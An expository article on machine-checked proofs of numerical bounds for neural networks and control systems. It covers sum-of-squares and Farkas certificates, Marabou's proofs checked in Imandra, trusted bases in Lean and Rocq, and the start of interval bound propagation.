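# Machine-Checked Proofs of Numerical Bounds for Neural Networks and Control Systems

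## Bounds, certificates and the programs that check them

A machine-checked proof of a numerical bound is a proof that some quantity stays within a stated limit, written so that a computer program can check each step. Researchers write these proofs for neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, and for control systems, such as the software that moves an aircraft's wing surfaces or runs a pacemaker. The limits usually come from numerical solvers. A solver works with rounded numbers and stops once its answer appears close enough, so its output supports a bound but doesn't prove it. Turning this evidence into a proof requires explicit data, a program that checks the data, and a reason to trust the program.

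### Two claims about infinitely many points

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A network that classifies them returns ten numbers, one per digit, and the largest of the ten marks its answer. Even accurate networks can be fragile. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, recalls the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that a change to the pixels too small to notice can flip a classification. An engineer would therefore like to know that the answer stays the same for every image within some distance ε of a given one. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write out a specification of this kind for MNIST with ε = 0.01. If $\hat{x}$ is the given image, $i$ its digit and $f_i$ the network's output for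 that digit, the claim is

$$f_i(x) - f_j(x) > 0 \quad\text{for every other digit } j \text{ and every } x \text{ with } |x_k - \hat{x}_k| \le 0.01 \text{ at each pixel } k.$$

The difference on the left is the class margin. Komendantskaya's definition of robustness requires that $\|f(\hat{x}) - f(x)\| \le \delta$ whenever $\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \epsilon$, without referring to classes. If no output changes by more than δ, no margin shrinks by more than 2δ, so an image whose margins all exceed 2δ is still assigned the same class.

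Testing cannot settle the matter. The permitted images fill a box with $2^{784}$ corners, about $10^{236}$, and that leaves out everything inside the box.

The claim about a controller has the added difficulty that a controller runs indefinitely. Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs*, uses as a running example a program that keeps three numbers in memory. They start at zero, and at each tick (every 10 milliseconds, say) the program replaces them with weighted sums of their old values and a sensor reading $u$ between −1 and 1. The update of $x_0$ is

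$$x_0 \leftarrow 0.9379\,x_0 - 0.0381\,x_1 - 0.0414\,x_2 + 0.0237\,u.$$

Safety here means that the three numbers never leave some bounded set, whatever the sensor delivers. No box works as that set for this controller. Roux gives the intuition in two dimensions, where a tick can turn the state a little as well as shrink it, and the corners of a turned box stick out of the old one. An ellipsoid, which has no corners, is the set where some quadratic polynomial $V(x)$ is at most 1. To prove safety, it is enough to show that $V(x) \le 1$ and $|u| \le 1$ together imply $V(x') \le 1$, where $x'$ is the state one tick later. The state starts inside the ellipsoid, so by induction it stays inside. Control theorists call $V$ a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that decreases along every trajectory once the input is switched off. Roux's analyser finds such an ellipsoid automatically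 and derives the bounds $|x_0| \le 0.4236$, $|x_1| \le 0.3371$ and $|x_2| \le 0.5251$.

Reasoning about one tick at a time avoids having to follow the loop forever, but the proof must still cover infinitely many states. Cordeiro and colleagues write the general problem as $\forall x : P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$. In our two examples, $P$ restricts $x$ to the pixel box or the ellipsoid, $f$ is the network or one tick of the loop, and $Q$ is an inequality on the result.

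### Finding and checking

A certificate is data that can be used to confirm an inequality without repeating the search that found the data. To show that a polynomial is never negative, the certificate can be a list of squares that add up to it. To show that $p(x) \ge 0$ wherever $q(x) \ge 0$, it is enough to give a polynomial σ, called a multiplier, such that neither σ nor $p - \sigma q$ is ever negative. When everything is linear, the multipliers are plain numbers, and the network verifier Marabou produces a list of them called a Farkas vector. A solver finds the squares or multipliers by searching a continuous space of coefficients, and nobody knows a practical limit on how high a degree the search may need. A checker only has to multiply out the polynomials and compare coefficients. On a six-variable controller for a system of coupled masses, Roux's analyser took 0.46 seconds to choose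 the shape of the ellipsoid, 0.16 seconds to find its size and 0.06 seconds to check the result.

Komendantskaya regards proving a neural network solver itself correct as close to infeasible, since a mature network verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms. This makes it appealing to use a checker, a program that only tests certificates. She argues that the checker has to be much simpler than the solver and that its own code needs strong guarantees of correctness. Marabou's original checker was simple enough, but it was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, and nobody had proved it correct. A later version in the theorem prover Imandra uses exact arithmetic and comes with a proof of correctness.

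Unchecked answers do go wrong. Roux describes a program that starts anywhere in the disc $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1.5^2$ and then repeats two assignments for ever: $x_1 \leftarrow x_1 x_2$, followed by $x_2 \leftarrow -x_1$. SDPT3, a widely used solver, reported a solution according to which the polynomial

$$p = 1 + 2.46\,x_1^2 + 2.46\,x_2^2 - 2.46\,x_1^2 x_2^2 - 5\times 10^{-7}(x_1^4 + x_2^4)$$

would stay at or above zero on every run. The standard error measures for the solution were all below $10^{-8}$. A pocket calculator is enough to refute it. Start at $x_1 = x_2 = 1.06$, which lies in the disc. The state after one pass is (1.124, −1.124), after two passes (−1.262, 1.262), and after three (−1.594, 1.594), where $p$ is about −2.4.

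Such failures probably come less from rounding than from these solvers' algorithm, which moves towards a solution in steps and stops before reaching it. Roux therefore expects that running the same algorithm in exact fractions would be far slower and still would not give trustworthy answers straight away.

A solver's "yes" means only that its search ended near a solution. When a certificate has been checked, a separate program has confirmed the inequality from explicit data, but that program could be wrong. A theorem removes this doubt because a proof assistant has accepted a proof, either of the inequality itself or that the checker passes only true inequalities. A checker with the second kind of proof is called a verified checker, and the proof shows that it is sound. A sound method never accepts a false claim, though it may fail to accept a true one.

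### Slack, in two small polynomials

Suppose the claim is that $x^2 - x + \tfrac{3}{10}$ is never negative. A certificate is the identity

$$x^2 - x + \tfrac{3}{10} = \left(x - \tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{20}.$$

The identity $x^2 - x + \tfrac3{10} = (x - \tfrac12)^2 + \tfrac1{20}$ proves that the polynomial on the left is nonnegative for every real $x$, because neither term on the right can be negative. Expanding the square gives $x^2 - x + \tfrac14$, and adding $\tfrac1{20}$ gives $x^2 - x + \tfrac3{10}$, which matches the left side. The polynomial is always at least $\tfrac1{20}$, and this margin is called the slack in the inequality.

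Slack allows a certificate to survive an imprecise solver. Say the solver returns $0.99(x - 0.505)^2$, which is visibly off. Subtracting this from the polynomial leaves $0.01x^2 - 0.0001x + 0.04752525$, and the leftover is itself a square plus a positive number:

$$x^2 - x + \tfrac{3}{10} = 0.99(x - 0.505)^2 + 0.01(x - 0.005)^2 + 0.047525.$$

This identity is exact, so it is as valid a certificate as the tidy one. Infinitely many others exist, and the solver only has to find an approximation to one of them.

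Now take $x^2 - \tfrac23 x + \tfrac19$, which equals $\left(x - \tfrac13\right)^2$. It is never negative either, but it touches zero at $x = \tfrac13$ and has no slack at all. Put 0.3333 for 1/3, as a solver might. The square becomes $x^2 - 0.6666x + 0.11108889$, and what remains of the polynomial after subtracting it is, in rounded figures,

$$-0.0000667\,x + 0.0000222.$$

This is a falling straight line. It crosses zero near $x = 0.3333$ and is negative for every larger $x$; at $x = 1$ it is about −0.000044. The polynomial is now a square plus a term that is sometimes negative, so this decomposition does not prove the original inequality, even though the inequality is true. More decimals make the line flatter, but it still goes negative. Choosing different squares does not help either. Since the polynomial is zero at 1/3, every square in a sum equal to it must also be zero there, which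 makes each one a multiple of $\left(x - \tfrac13\right)^2$, so the certificate must contain 1/3 exactly.

Ordinary floating-point hardware cannot store 1/3 exactly. A standard 64-bit floating-point value is a whole number of at most 53 binary digits times a power of two, and the processor rounds most results to the nearest such value, with a relative error of up to about $10^{-16}$. Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing 1/3 as the pair of integers 1 and 3, but the fractions grow as the computation proceeds. For example, squaring 3333/10000 gives 11108889/100000000. Roux warns that in computations on large matrices, the size of the fractions can grow exponentially.

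A common fix is to round the solver's output to simple fractions (whole numbers first, then halves, then thirds) and test each candidate exactly. For example, 0.3333 rounds to 0, then 1/2, then 1/3, which passes. This method tends to fail on large problems and on problems whose coefficients are not simple fractions. Controllers often do not need it, because engineers design them to tolerate many small errors, so the inequalities that matter usually hold with some slack.

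### Kernels and proof by reflection

In a proof assistant, a person builds a proof, usually with a lot of automated help, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. Proof assistants include Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Lean, Isabelle and Imandra. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that faults in the automation do no harm because the kernel rejects any invalid proof.

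For a polynomial with three coefficients, a user can have the kernel check the expansion line by line. A certificate with many thousands of numbers would make such a proof enormous. Proof by reflection avoids this by proving a fact about the checker once and then running the checker inside the logic. A toy version for the polynomials above fits in a few lines. Let check(b, c, h, r) return true when $b = -2h$, $c = h^2 + r$ and $r \ge 0$, with all four numbers exact fractions. Under those conditions $x^2 + bx + c = (x - h)^2 + r$, which gives the theorem:

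$$\text{check}(b, c, h, r) = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; x^2 + bx + c \ge 0 \text{ for every real } x.$$

From then on, each new polynomial requires one evaluation of check. The call check(−1, 3/10, 1/2, 1/20) returns true, and the inequality follows. The call check(−2/3, 1/9, 1/3, 0) also returns true. If 1/3 is replaced with 0.3333, the call returns false because −0.6666 does not equal −2/3, and this leaves the inequality undecided.

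ValidSDP, a Rocq library that Roux wrote with Érik Martin-Dorel, has the same structure on a larger scale, with a matrix in place of $h$ and $r$. An outside solver supplies the data. Errors in the solver or the code that calls it cannot make the proof unsound; at worst, the checker returns false.

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for its final claim to hold, and it depends partly on how the checker is evaluated. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (2026) describes two options in Lean. With `decide`, the kernel evaluates the checker, which adds nothing to the trusted base but is best suited to small computations. `native_decide` runs compiled code and inserts the result as an axiom, which adds the compiler to the trusted base.

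Published proofs use both kernel evaluation and compiled evaluation. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below $10^{14}$* (2026), a number-theory proof with thousands of separate certificates, forbids compiled evaluation, though it acknowledges that compiled evaluation is dramatically faster. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) runs 25 checkers as code outside the kernel and lists what a reader must therefore trust, including the compiler, the interpreter and the library routines for large numbers. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, readers can detect any use of compiled evaluation with the command that prints a theorem's axioms.

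Kernels also have soundness bugs, which let them accept a proof of False, from which any statement follows. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls such bugs rare but not non-existent. Lean's developers fixed one in July 2026, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more, two in the kernel and one in the software it runs on. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models, and all three need a deliberately constructed input. A second, independently written kernel is a good defence but not a complete one, because nanoda, an outside checker for Lean proofs, also accepted one of the three bogus proofs.

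OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a bug in Rocq that stops the kernel from enforcing one of its consistency rules while Rocq still displays the rule as active. Rocq then accepts a proof of False, and the command that lists a proof's assumptions shows none. Such bugs matter little for a numerical certificate from an honest solver, since nobody is trying to trick the kernel, but they matter more when the proof comes from an untrusted party. One remedy is to verify the kernel itself, and *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) cites Candle, a certified kernel for the proof assistant HOL Light, as a case where this has worked.

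Even a perfect kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches the intended claim. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, separates this question from two others: whether the statement follows from the axioms and whether the checking software works. If someone defines "robust" wrongly, a correct proof will establish a different property from the one intended.

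### Deductive verifiers and SMT solvers

A deductive verifier, such as Frama-C for C code or Dafny for programs in its own language, takes a program and a specification. For the three-variable controller, the specification of one tick has a precondition ($V(x) \le 1$ and $|u| \le 1$) and a postcondition ($V(x') \le 1$). The verifier turns the code and these conditions into logical formulas that, if true, guarantee that the code meets its specification.

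The formulas go to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver such as Z3 or Alt-Ergo, which combines a search over true-or-false choices with specialised procedures for arithmetic and other domains. To prove a formula, the solver looks for a counterexample. Given $x^2 - x + \tfrac{3}{10} \ge 0$, it searches for a real $x$ with $x^2 - x + \tfrac{3}{10} < 0$ and, if the proof succeeds, reports that none exists. The verifier usually accepts this report without having a kernel check a proof.

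So the trusted base is larger, because it contains the whole SMT solver and the translation from code to formulas, including the verifier's model of how C handles memory. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), which moves a proof about cryptographic hardware from Z3 and cvc5 to Lean, reports that each solver has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and no formal proof of correctness. The earlier work ran 363 queries through both solvers and found no disagreements. This is good evidence against a bug in just one solver, but weaker evidence against a mistake in the Python code that encoded the problem for both.

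A deductive verifier has the advantage of working on the program text that an engineer will compile, whereas a theorem in Rocq or Lean is often about a mathematical function that somebody believes the program computes. The two approaches can also be combined. Lean's `bv_decide` command sends a logic problem to an outside solver and checks the solver's refutation with a verified function, so it cannot accept a wrong answer from the solver.

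### Where a numerical result and a formal one can part

1. The solver's answer can be false, as SDPT3's was, while its error measures look excellent.
2. The checker's code can contain a mistake, or can round where the argument needs exact numbers, and then it may pass a bad certificate.
3. The running system computes in floating-point arithmetic while the theorem often concerns real numbers, a gap that Roux keeps apart from the solver's own rounding and closes for simple controllers by bounding the program's rounding errors and checking that they fit within the slack.
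4. The model of the world can be wrong: in Komendantskaya's example of a car with a neural controller, the guarantee against a collision assumes that the car in front holds a constant speed.

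## Linear certificates: Marabou's proofs checked in Imandra

Marabou handles networks built from weighted sums and one nonlinear function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Because the ReLU is the only nonlinear function, a proof that no bad input exists amounts to adding linear equations together, and a reader can check a small proof by hand.

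### From a network to equations and bounds

A verifier searches for a counterexample to the desired property. Its query combines the limits on the input with the negation of that property, and any input that satisfies both is a counterexample. If one exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and running the network on that input confirms it. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds, but there is no input to run, so an UNSAT answer needs some other certificate.

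Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, use a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

$$z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2,\quad z_2 = x_2 - x_1,\quad f_1 = \text{ReLU}(z_1),\quad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(z_2),\quad y = 2f_2 - f_1.$$

Both inputs range over [0, 1], and the query asks whether $y$ can lie in [4, 5]. For each ReLU, Marabou adds an auxiliary variable $a_i = f_i - z_i$, which is never negative because a ReLU never returns less than its input. The linear part of the network is then five equations:

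$$\begin{aligned}
\text{row 1:}\quad & 2x_1 + x_2 - z_1 = 0\\
\text{row 2:}\quad & -x_1 + x_2 - z_2 = 0\\
\text{row 3:}\quad & -f_1 + 2f_2 - y = 0\\
\text{row 4:}\quad & -z_1 + f_1 - a_1 = 0\\
\text{row 5:}\quad & -z_2 + f_2 - a_2 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

In matrix form this is $Ax = 0$, where $x$ now lists all nine variables and $A$ has five rows and nine columns. Every variable also has a lower and an upper bound. The query supplies the bounds on the inputs and the output, and Marabou gets the others by pushing the input ranges forward through the network:

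$$z_1, f_1, a_1 \in [0,3],\quad z_2 \in [-1,1],\quad f_2 \in [0,1],\quad a_2 \in [0,2],\quad y \in [4,5].$$

The last part is the pair of ReLU constraints, which the equations don't capture. The five rows and the bounds alone would allow $f_2$ to be 1 while $z_2$ is 0.

A ReLU has two linear pieces. In its inactive phase, $z \le 0$ and $f = 0$. In its active phase, $z \ge 0$ and $f = z$, which is the same as $a = 0$. The auxiliary variable $a$ lets the solver fix either phase by changing only variable bounds, so the matrix $A$ stays the same throughout the search.

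Marabou first solves the equations and bounds while ignoring the ReLU constraints. If they have no solution, the query is UNSAT. If they have a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, that solution contains a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks a ReLU, splits the query into an inactive and an active case, and treats each case the same way. It can also split on a single variable, with $x_i \le k$ in one case and $x_i \ge k$ in the other. The splits form a tree. An UNSAT answer means that the linear system at every leaf has no solution, and the certificate has to show this for each leaf.

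### The Farkas lemma

The Farkas lemma is a classical result about when a linear system has a solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, put it in a form that suits networks. Given $Ax = 0$ and $l \le x \le u$, exactly one of these holds:

- some $x$ within the bounds solves the equations;
- there is a vector $w$, with one number per equation, such that $w^{\mathsf T}Ax < 0$ for every $x$ within the bounds.

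Such a $w$ is called a contradiction vector. It rules out a solution because every $x$ within the bounds gives $w^{\mathsf T}Ax < 0$, whereas $Ax = 0$ would give $w^{\mathsf T}Ax = 0$.

A checker relies only on that direction. The other direction guarantees that whenever there is no solution, a contradiction vector exists for the solver to find.

A checker can't try every $x$, but it doesn't need to. It computes $c = w^{\mathsf T}A$, which has one coefficient per variable. The sum $\sum c_i x_i$ is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. So the checker computes

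$$M = \sum_{c_i > 0} c_i u_i + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i l_i$$

and accepts $w$ if $M < 0$. This takes one vector-matrix product and one sum, with no searching.

### The example, leaf by leaf

The example's proof tree has a single split, on the second ReLU. In the inactive leaf, $z_2 \le 0$ and $f_2 = 0$. The contradiction vector $w = (0,0,1,0,0)$ picks out row 3, which gives the expression $-f_1 + 2f_2 - y$. Its maximum is $M = -4$, at $f_1 = 0$, $f_2 = 0$ and $y = 4$, so no solution exists.

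In the active leaf, $z_2 \ge 0$ and $a_2 = 0$. The conference slides of Desmartin and colleagues print the vector $(0,0,1,-2,0)$ here, which turns out to be a misprint. It subtracts twice row 4, which belongs to the other ReLU, and gives

$$2z_1 - 3f_1 + 2f_2 + 2a_1 - y,\qquad M = 6 - 0 + 2 + 6 - 4 = 10.$$

A checker would reject it. Moving the −2 to row 5 repairs the certificate. The vector $(0,0,1,0,-2)$ gives

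$$-f_1 + 2z_2 + 2a_2 - y,\qquad M = 0 + 2 + 0 - 4 = -2.$$

The example doesn't need the split, which is there only for illustration. Before any split, $f_2$ is at most 1, so row 3 alone gives $M = 0 + 2 - 4 = -2$. The split is needed for a slightly harder query, whether $y$ can lie in [1.5, 5]. The equations and bounds then have a solution, with $f_2 = a_2 = 1$, $y = 2$ and the other six variables at 0. This solution violates $f_2 = \text{ReLU}(z_2)$, but it satisfies all the linear constraints, so by the Farkas lemma no contradiction vector exists at the root.

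After the split, row 3 still refutes the inactive leaf, with $M = -1.5$. The active leaf takes all five rows. With $w = (-1, 2, 1, 1, -2)$, the intermediate variables cancel and leave

$$-4x_1 + x_2 - a_1 + 2a_2 - y,\qquad M = 0 + 1 - 0 + 0 - 1.5 = -0.5.$$

This makes sense, since $y = x_2 - 4x_1$ whenever both ReLUs are active, and that is never more than 1.

The certificates also tolerate rounding in $w$. Suppose a solver returns $(0,0,1.001,0,-1.999)$ for the active leaf of the original query. The two $f_2$ terms no longer cancel, leaving $0.003f_2$. Since $f_2$ is at most 1, this adds at most 0.003, and $M$ comes to −2.002. The certificate remains valid as long as the contradiction has enough slack to cover the error.

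### Where the vectors come from

Marabou solves the linear part with the simplex algorithm, which repeatedly adds multiples of some equations to others until it finds a solution or can make no further progress. Isac and colleagues show that the algorithm fails to progress only when some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, and that Marabou can then construct a contradiction vector from the algorithm's steps.

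Their example is a chain of two ReLUs with $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$, $z_2 = -2f_1$ and $y = f_2$, where $x_1 \in [2,3]$ and $x_2 \in [-1,1]$. With both ReLUs active, simplex combines the original rows with the multipliers $(-2, 1, 0, -2, 0)$ to get $z_2 = -2x_1 + 2x_2$. The right-hand side is at most $-2\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 1 = -2$, but an active ReLU requires $z_2 \ge 0$, so the multipliers form a contradiction vector. Producing proofs slowed Marabou by an average of 5.7% on networks from ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system.

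The 2022 C++ checker uses floating-point arithmetic, which makes the test $M < 0$ unreliable because rounding can change the sign of a sum near zero. For example, the equation $x_1 - x_2 - x_3 = 0$ has a solution when the bounds fix the variables at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. But in standard 64-bit arithmetic $0.3 - 0.1 - 0.2$ comes out as about $-2.8 \times 10^{-17}$, so a checker that only compared this number with zero would accept $w = (1)$ as proof that there is no solution. Requiring $M$ to be below a small negative threshold would block this case, but someone would have to prove that the threshold is far enough below zero for every network.

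### The checker in Imandra

Imandra is both a theorem prover and a programming language based on a subset of OCaml. Desmartin and colleagues wrote their checker in it, so the soundness theorem applies to the same code that runs. The checker uses exact arithmetic.

A certificate is a tree. Each leaf holds a contradiction vector, and each inner node holds a split and two subtrees. The checking function, `check_tree`, starts at the root with the query's matrix $A$, bounds $l$ and $u$ and list $C$ of ReLU constraints:

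1. At an inner node, it confirms that a ReLU split refers to a constraint that is actually in $C$. It works out the new bounds for the two cases itself, so a certificate can't smuggle in bounds that are too tight. Then it checks both subtrees.
2. At a leaf, it builds the combination of equations and bounds that $w$ calls for and tests whether the result is a negative constant.

For the inactive leaf of the example, the combination is

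$$(-f_1 + 2f_2 - y) + 2(0 - f_2) + (f_1 - 0) + (y - 4) = -4.$$

In any solution, the first bracket would be zero and the other terms would be zero or more, so their total could not be −4. When a check fails, the checker can report the faulty part of the tree, which points to the stage of the search where Marabou failed to produce a correct proof.

The soundness theorem covers every query and every tree $T$:

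$$\texttt{check\_tree}(A,u,l,C,T) = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no } x \text{ satisfies } Ax = 0,\; l \le x \le u \text{ and all the constraints in } C.$$

The proof is by induction on the tree. For leaves, it uses the Farkas lemma, which Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra only in the direction they needed. Their proof of the lemma shows that a valid certificate is negative at every point but would be zero or more at any solution, so no solution exists. It is nearly 200 lines long, including auxiliary lemmas.

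They proved the lemma for lists of polynomials rather than matrices, because Imandra's automation works better on that form. They then had to show that the polynomials and the matrix query have the same meaning. For the equations, this was an easy induction on the rows of $A$. The proof for the bounds was harder, because one function builds the bound on the $i$-th variable by looking up position $i$, while another tests the bounds by walking down the list.

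For inner nodes, the proof must show that a split loses no solutions. Suppose $x$ solves the parent query and the split is on $f = \text{ReLU}(z)$. If $z < 0$, then $f = 0$ and $x$ lies within the bounds of the inactive case. If $z \ge 0$, then $a = 0$ and $x$ lies within the bounds of the active case. Either way, $x$ solves one of the child queries. If both subtrees pass the check, then by the induction hypothesis neither child has a solution, so the parent has none either.

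### What it costs

Desmartin and colleagues ran the checker on proofs about two networks. One predicts collisions between two vehicles that follow curved paths at different speeds, and the other steers a robot. They excluded proofs that were 5 MB or larger, which removed 17 of the 293 collision proofs and 33 of the 213 robot proofs. Both checkers accepted all the remaining proofs.

| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
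|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's search (average) | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker (average) | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker (average) | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

They report an overhead of 4.56 to 4.76 times the original verification and checking time. The averages suggest that this is Imandra's time divided by Marabou's, so searching and then checking takes between 5.5 and 6 times as long as searching alone. Compared with the C++ checker, Imandra is about 900 times slower on the robot proofs and about 8,000 times slower on the collision proofs.

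In Imandra, checking takes longer than the search, although it is supposed to be faster and was for the C++ program. Exact fractions account for some of the slowness, but Desmartin and colleagues also blame their data structures. They store rows as plain lists, which are convenient for induction but slow for lookups, and they store every zero. Even in the small example, 30 of the 45 entries in $A$ are zero. The team expects other structures, such as maps, to speed up checking significantly, but hasn't measured this.

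They also suggest that Imandra's time may be proportional to Marabou's whatever the size of the network, and say that this needs more investigation. More investigation is needed because Marabou's average times on the two benchmarks are almost the same, so the data can't show how Imandra's time varies with Marabou's. Because of the 5 MB limit, nothing is known about the largest proofs, where speed would matter most.

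### What the theorem leaves out

The biggest omission is bound-tightening lemmas. During its search, Marabou uses the ReLU constraints to tighten bounds without splitting. For example, it can derive $z \le 2$ from $f \le 2$. These steps aren't linear combinations of equations, so a contradiction vector can't justify them directly. Desmartin and colleagues implemented the lemmas in Imandra but did not prove them sound, and switched them off in Marabou for the benchmarks. They describe the lemmas as key to scaling to larger queries, so the verified checker currently works with a slower version of Marabou than most users would want.

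The proof covers ReLU and the identity function. Other piecewise linear functions, such as max pooling (which returns the largest of several inputs), should be fairly easy to add. Smooth activations are harder because Marabou replaces them with approximations and produces no proofs for the approximations.

The theorem also covers only the query $(A, u, l, C)$, not the network. Marabou translates the network into a matrix and computes the starting bounds, and the checker takes both as given. If Marabou dropped a weight or made a starting bound too tight, Imandra could correctly prove that the resulting system has no solution even though the network had a counterexample. Desmartin and colleagues list closing this gap as future work. Because the variables are real numbers, the theorem also doesn't cover the rounding that happens when the network runs.

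### Why certificates can grow exponentially

Each split can double the number of leaves, and every leaf needs a vector. Isac and colleagues note that the search tree can be exponential in the number of ReLUs. It isn't hard to build a network for which every tree of ReLU splits must be exponentially large.

Suppose a network has $n$ inputs, each between −1 and 1, and feeds each into its own ReLU, so that $f_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. Its output is $y = \sum (2f_i - x_i)$, and the question is whether $y$ can reach $n + 1$. It cannot, because $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x = |x|$, so $y$ is at most $n$.

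At a leaf where the $i$-th ReLU has not been split, the linear system allows $x_i = -1$ together with $f_i = 1$, which contributes 3 to the output. Each of the other ReLUs can contribute 1, with $x_j = 1$ if it is active and $x_j = -1$ if it is inactive. The total is then $n + 2$, so the linear system has a solution and no contradiction vector exists. Every leaf must therefore come after splits on all $n$ ReLUs, which makes $2^n$ leaves. With 32 ReLUs, as in the robot network, that would be about 4.3 billion vectors, one per leaf.

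In this case, the proof needs no splits if the verifier also uses the constraint $f_i \le (x_i + 1)/2$, which is part of the linear relaxation used in bound-propagation methods. Each term $2f_i - x_i$ is then at most 1.

A more general obstacle probably affects every certificate format. Deciding whether a bound on a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, as Isac and colleagues recall. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates, and here a counterexample is such a certificate. If every "no counterexample" answer also had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most complexity theorists doubt this, though nobody has ruled it out. If they are right, some certificates in every format must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. This does not prove exponential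 growth, which the example above shows only for trees of ReLU splits.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues report in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that verification proofs tend to be extremely large, which limits their use.

### Newer formats

*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) pairs Marabou with a SAT solver, a program that searches over true-or-false choices, to reduce the size of the search. The SAT solver chooses the phases of the ReLUs and Marabou handles the linear part. When Marabou finds a contradiction, Picid works out which phase choices the proof used. If a leaf lies below ten splits but its proof uses only three of them, the SAT solver rules out that combination of three choices everywhere in the tree.

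Picid writes its proofs in Alethe, an existing format for SMT solvers, so several independent checkers can read them. An Alethe proof needs a multiplier for every bound as well as for every equation, but Marabou's $w$ covers only the equations. Picid recovers the missing multipliers from $c = w^{\mathsf T}A$, using arbitrary-precision arithmetic for this one step. If a vector $w$ fails Marabou's sanity check, Picid leaves a marked hole in the proof for another solver to fill.

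The evaluation used networks of 64 to 1,024 neurons, including MNIST classifiers. Over 99.9% of the proofs passed an independent checker called Carcara. For one query, Picid's answer was wrong, and the proof indicated which steps could have caused the error, which is good evidence that certificates catch real mistakes. Carcara uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic but is not formally verified. According to Isac and colleagues, the only formally verified checker built for network verifiers is the one in Imandra, which is limited to small networks because it doesn't support basic optimisations. They also say that verified checkers for Alethe can read Picid's proofs, but their evaluation used only Carcara.

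Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proposes certificates made of exact fractions, including a kind that would cover some bound-tightening steps. Write all the constraints as $Av \le b$, where $v$ lists the variables. An entailment certificate for a new inequality $c^{\mathsf T}v \le \tau$ is a vector $m$ of fractions with

$$m \ge 0,\qquad m^{\mathsf T}A = c^{\mathsf T},\qquad m^{\mathsf T}b \le \tau.$$

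The new inequality is a sum of old ones, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. In the two-ReLU example, adding $y - 2f_2 + f_1 \le 0$, twice $f_2 \le 1$ and once $-f_1 \le 0$ gives $y \le 2$. Adding $-y \le -4$ then gives $0 \le -2$, which refutes the query. The multipliers $m$ are a Farkas certificate in Gokavarapu's form, which requires $m^{\mathsf T}A = 0$ and $m^{\mathsf T}b < 0$.

The variables must cancel exactly here, so the multipliers can't be slightly off, as Marabou's $w$ can, unless someone first adjusts the multipliers on the bounds to absorb the error. Gokavarapu also proves that a system in $d$ variables needs at most $d + 1$ nonzero multipliers, regardless of the number of constraints. With nine variables the limit is ten, and the refutation above uses four. This limits the number of nonzero entries in each vector but not the number of leaves.

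To keep the stored inequalities short, the proposal clears denominators and divides out common factors, so $\tfrac12 x \le \tfrac13$ becomes $3x \le 2$. Gokavarapu gives proofs and small worked examples but lists no benchmark among the contributions, so it is unclear how long the fractions would get on a network of realistic size.

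## Bound propagation: TorchLean's certificate checker in Lean

The inequality $f_i \le (x_i+1)/2$, which removed the need for $2^n$ leaves in the example above, bounds a ReLU from above by a straight line. The fastest network verifiers work mostly with lines like this. They carry bounds through the network layer by layer, usually on a graphics processor (GPU), and split the problem only when the bounds are too loose.

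### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron from the bounds of the previous layer. For each bound on a weighted sum, it uses the lower or upper end of each input's interval, depending on the sign of the weight, as the Farkas check does when it computes $M$. For a ReLU, it applies the function to both ends, so [−1, 2] becomes [0, 2].

Take a small classifier with two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

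$$z_1 = x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12,\quad z_2 = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12,\quad f_1 = \text{ReLU}(z_1) + \tfrac32,\quad f_2 = \text{ReLU}(z_2).$$

The claim is that class 1 has the higher score everywhere, which means the class margin $m = f_1 - f_2$ is always positive. This is true because $z_1 - z_2 = x_2 \ge -1$ and a ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so $m \ge \tfrac12$.

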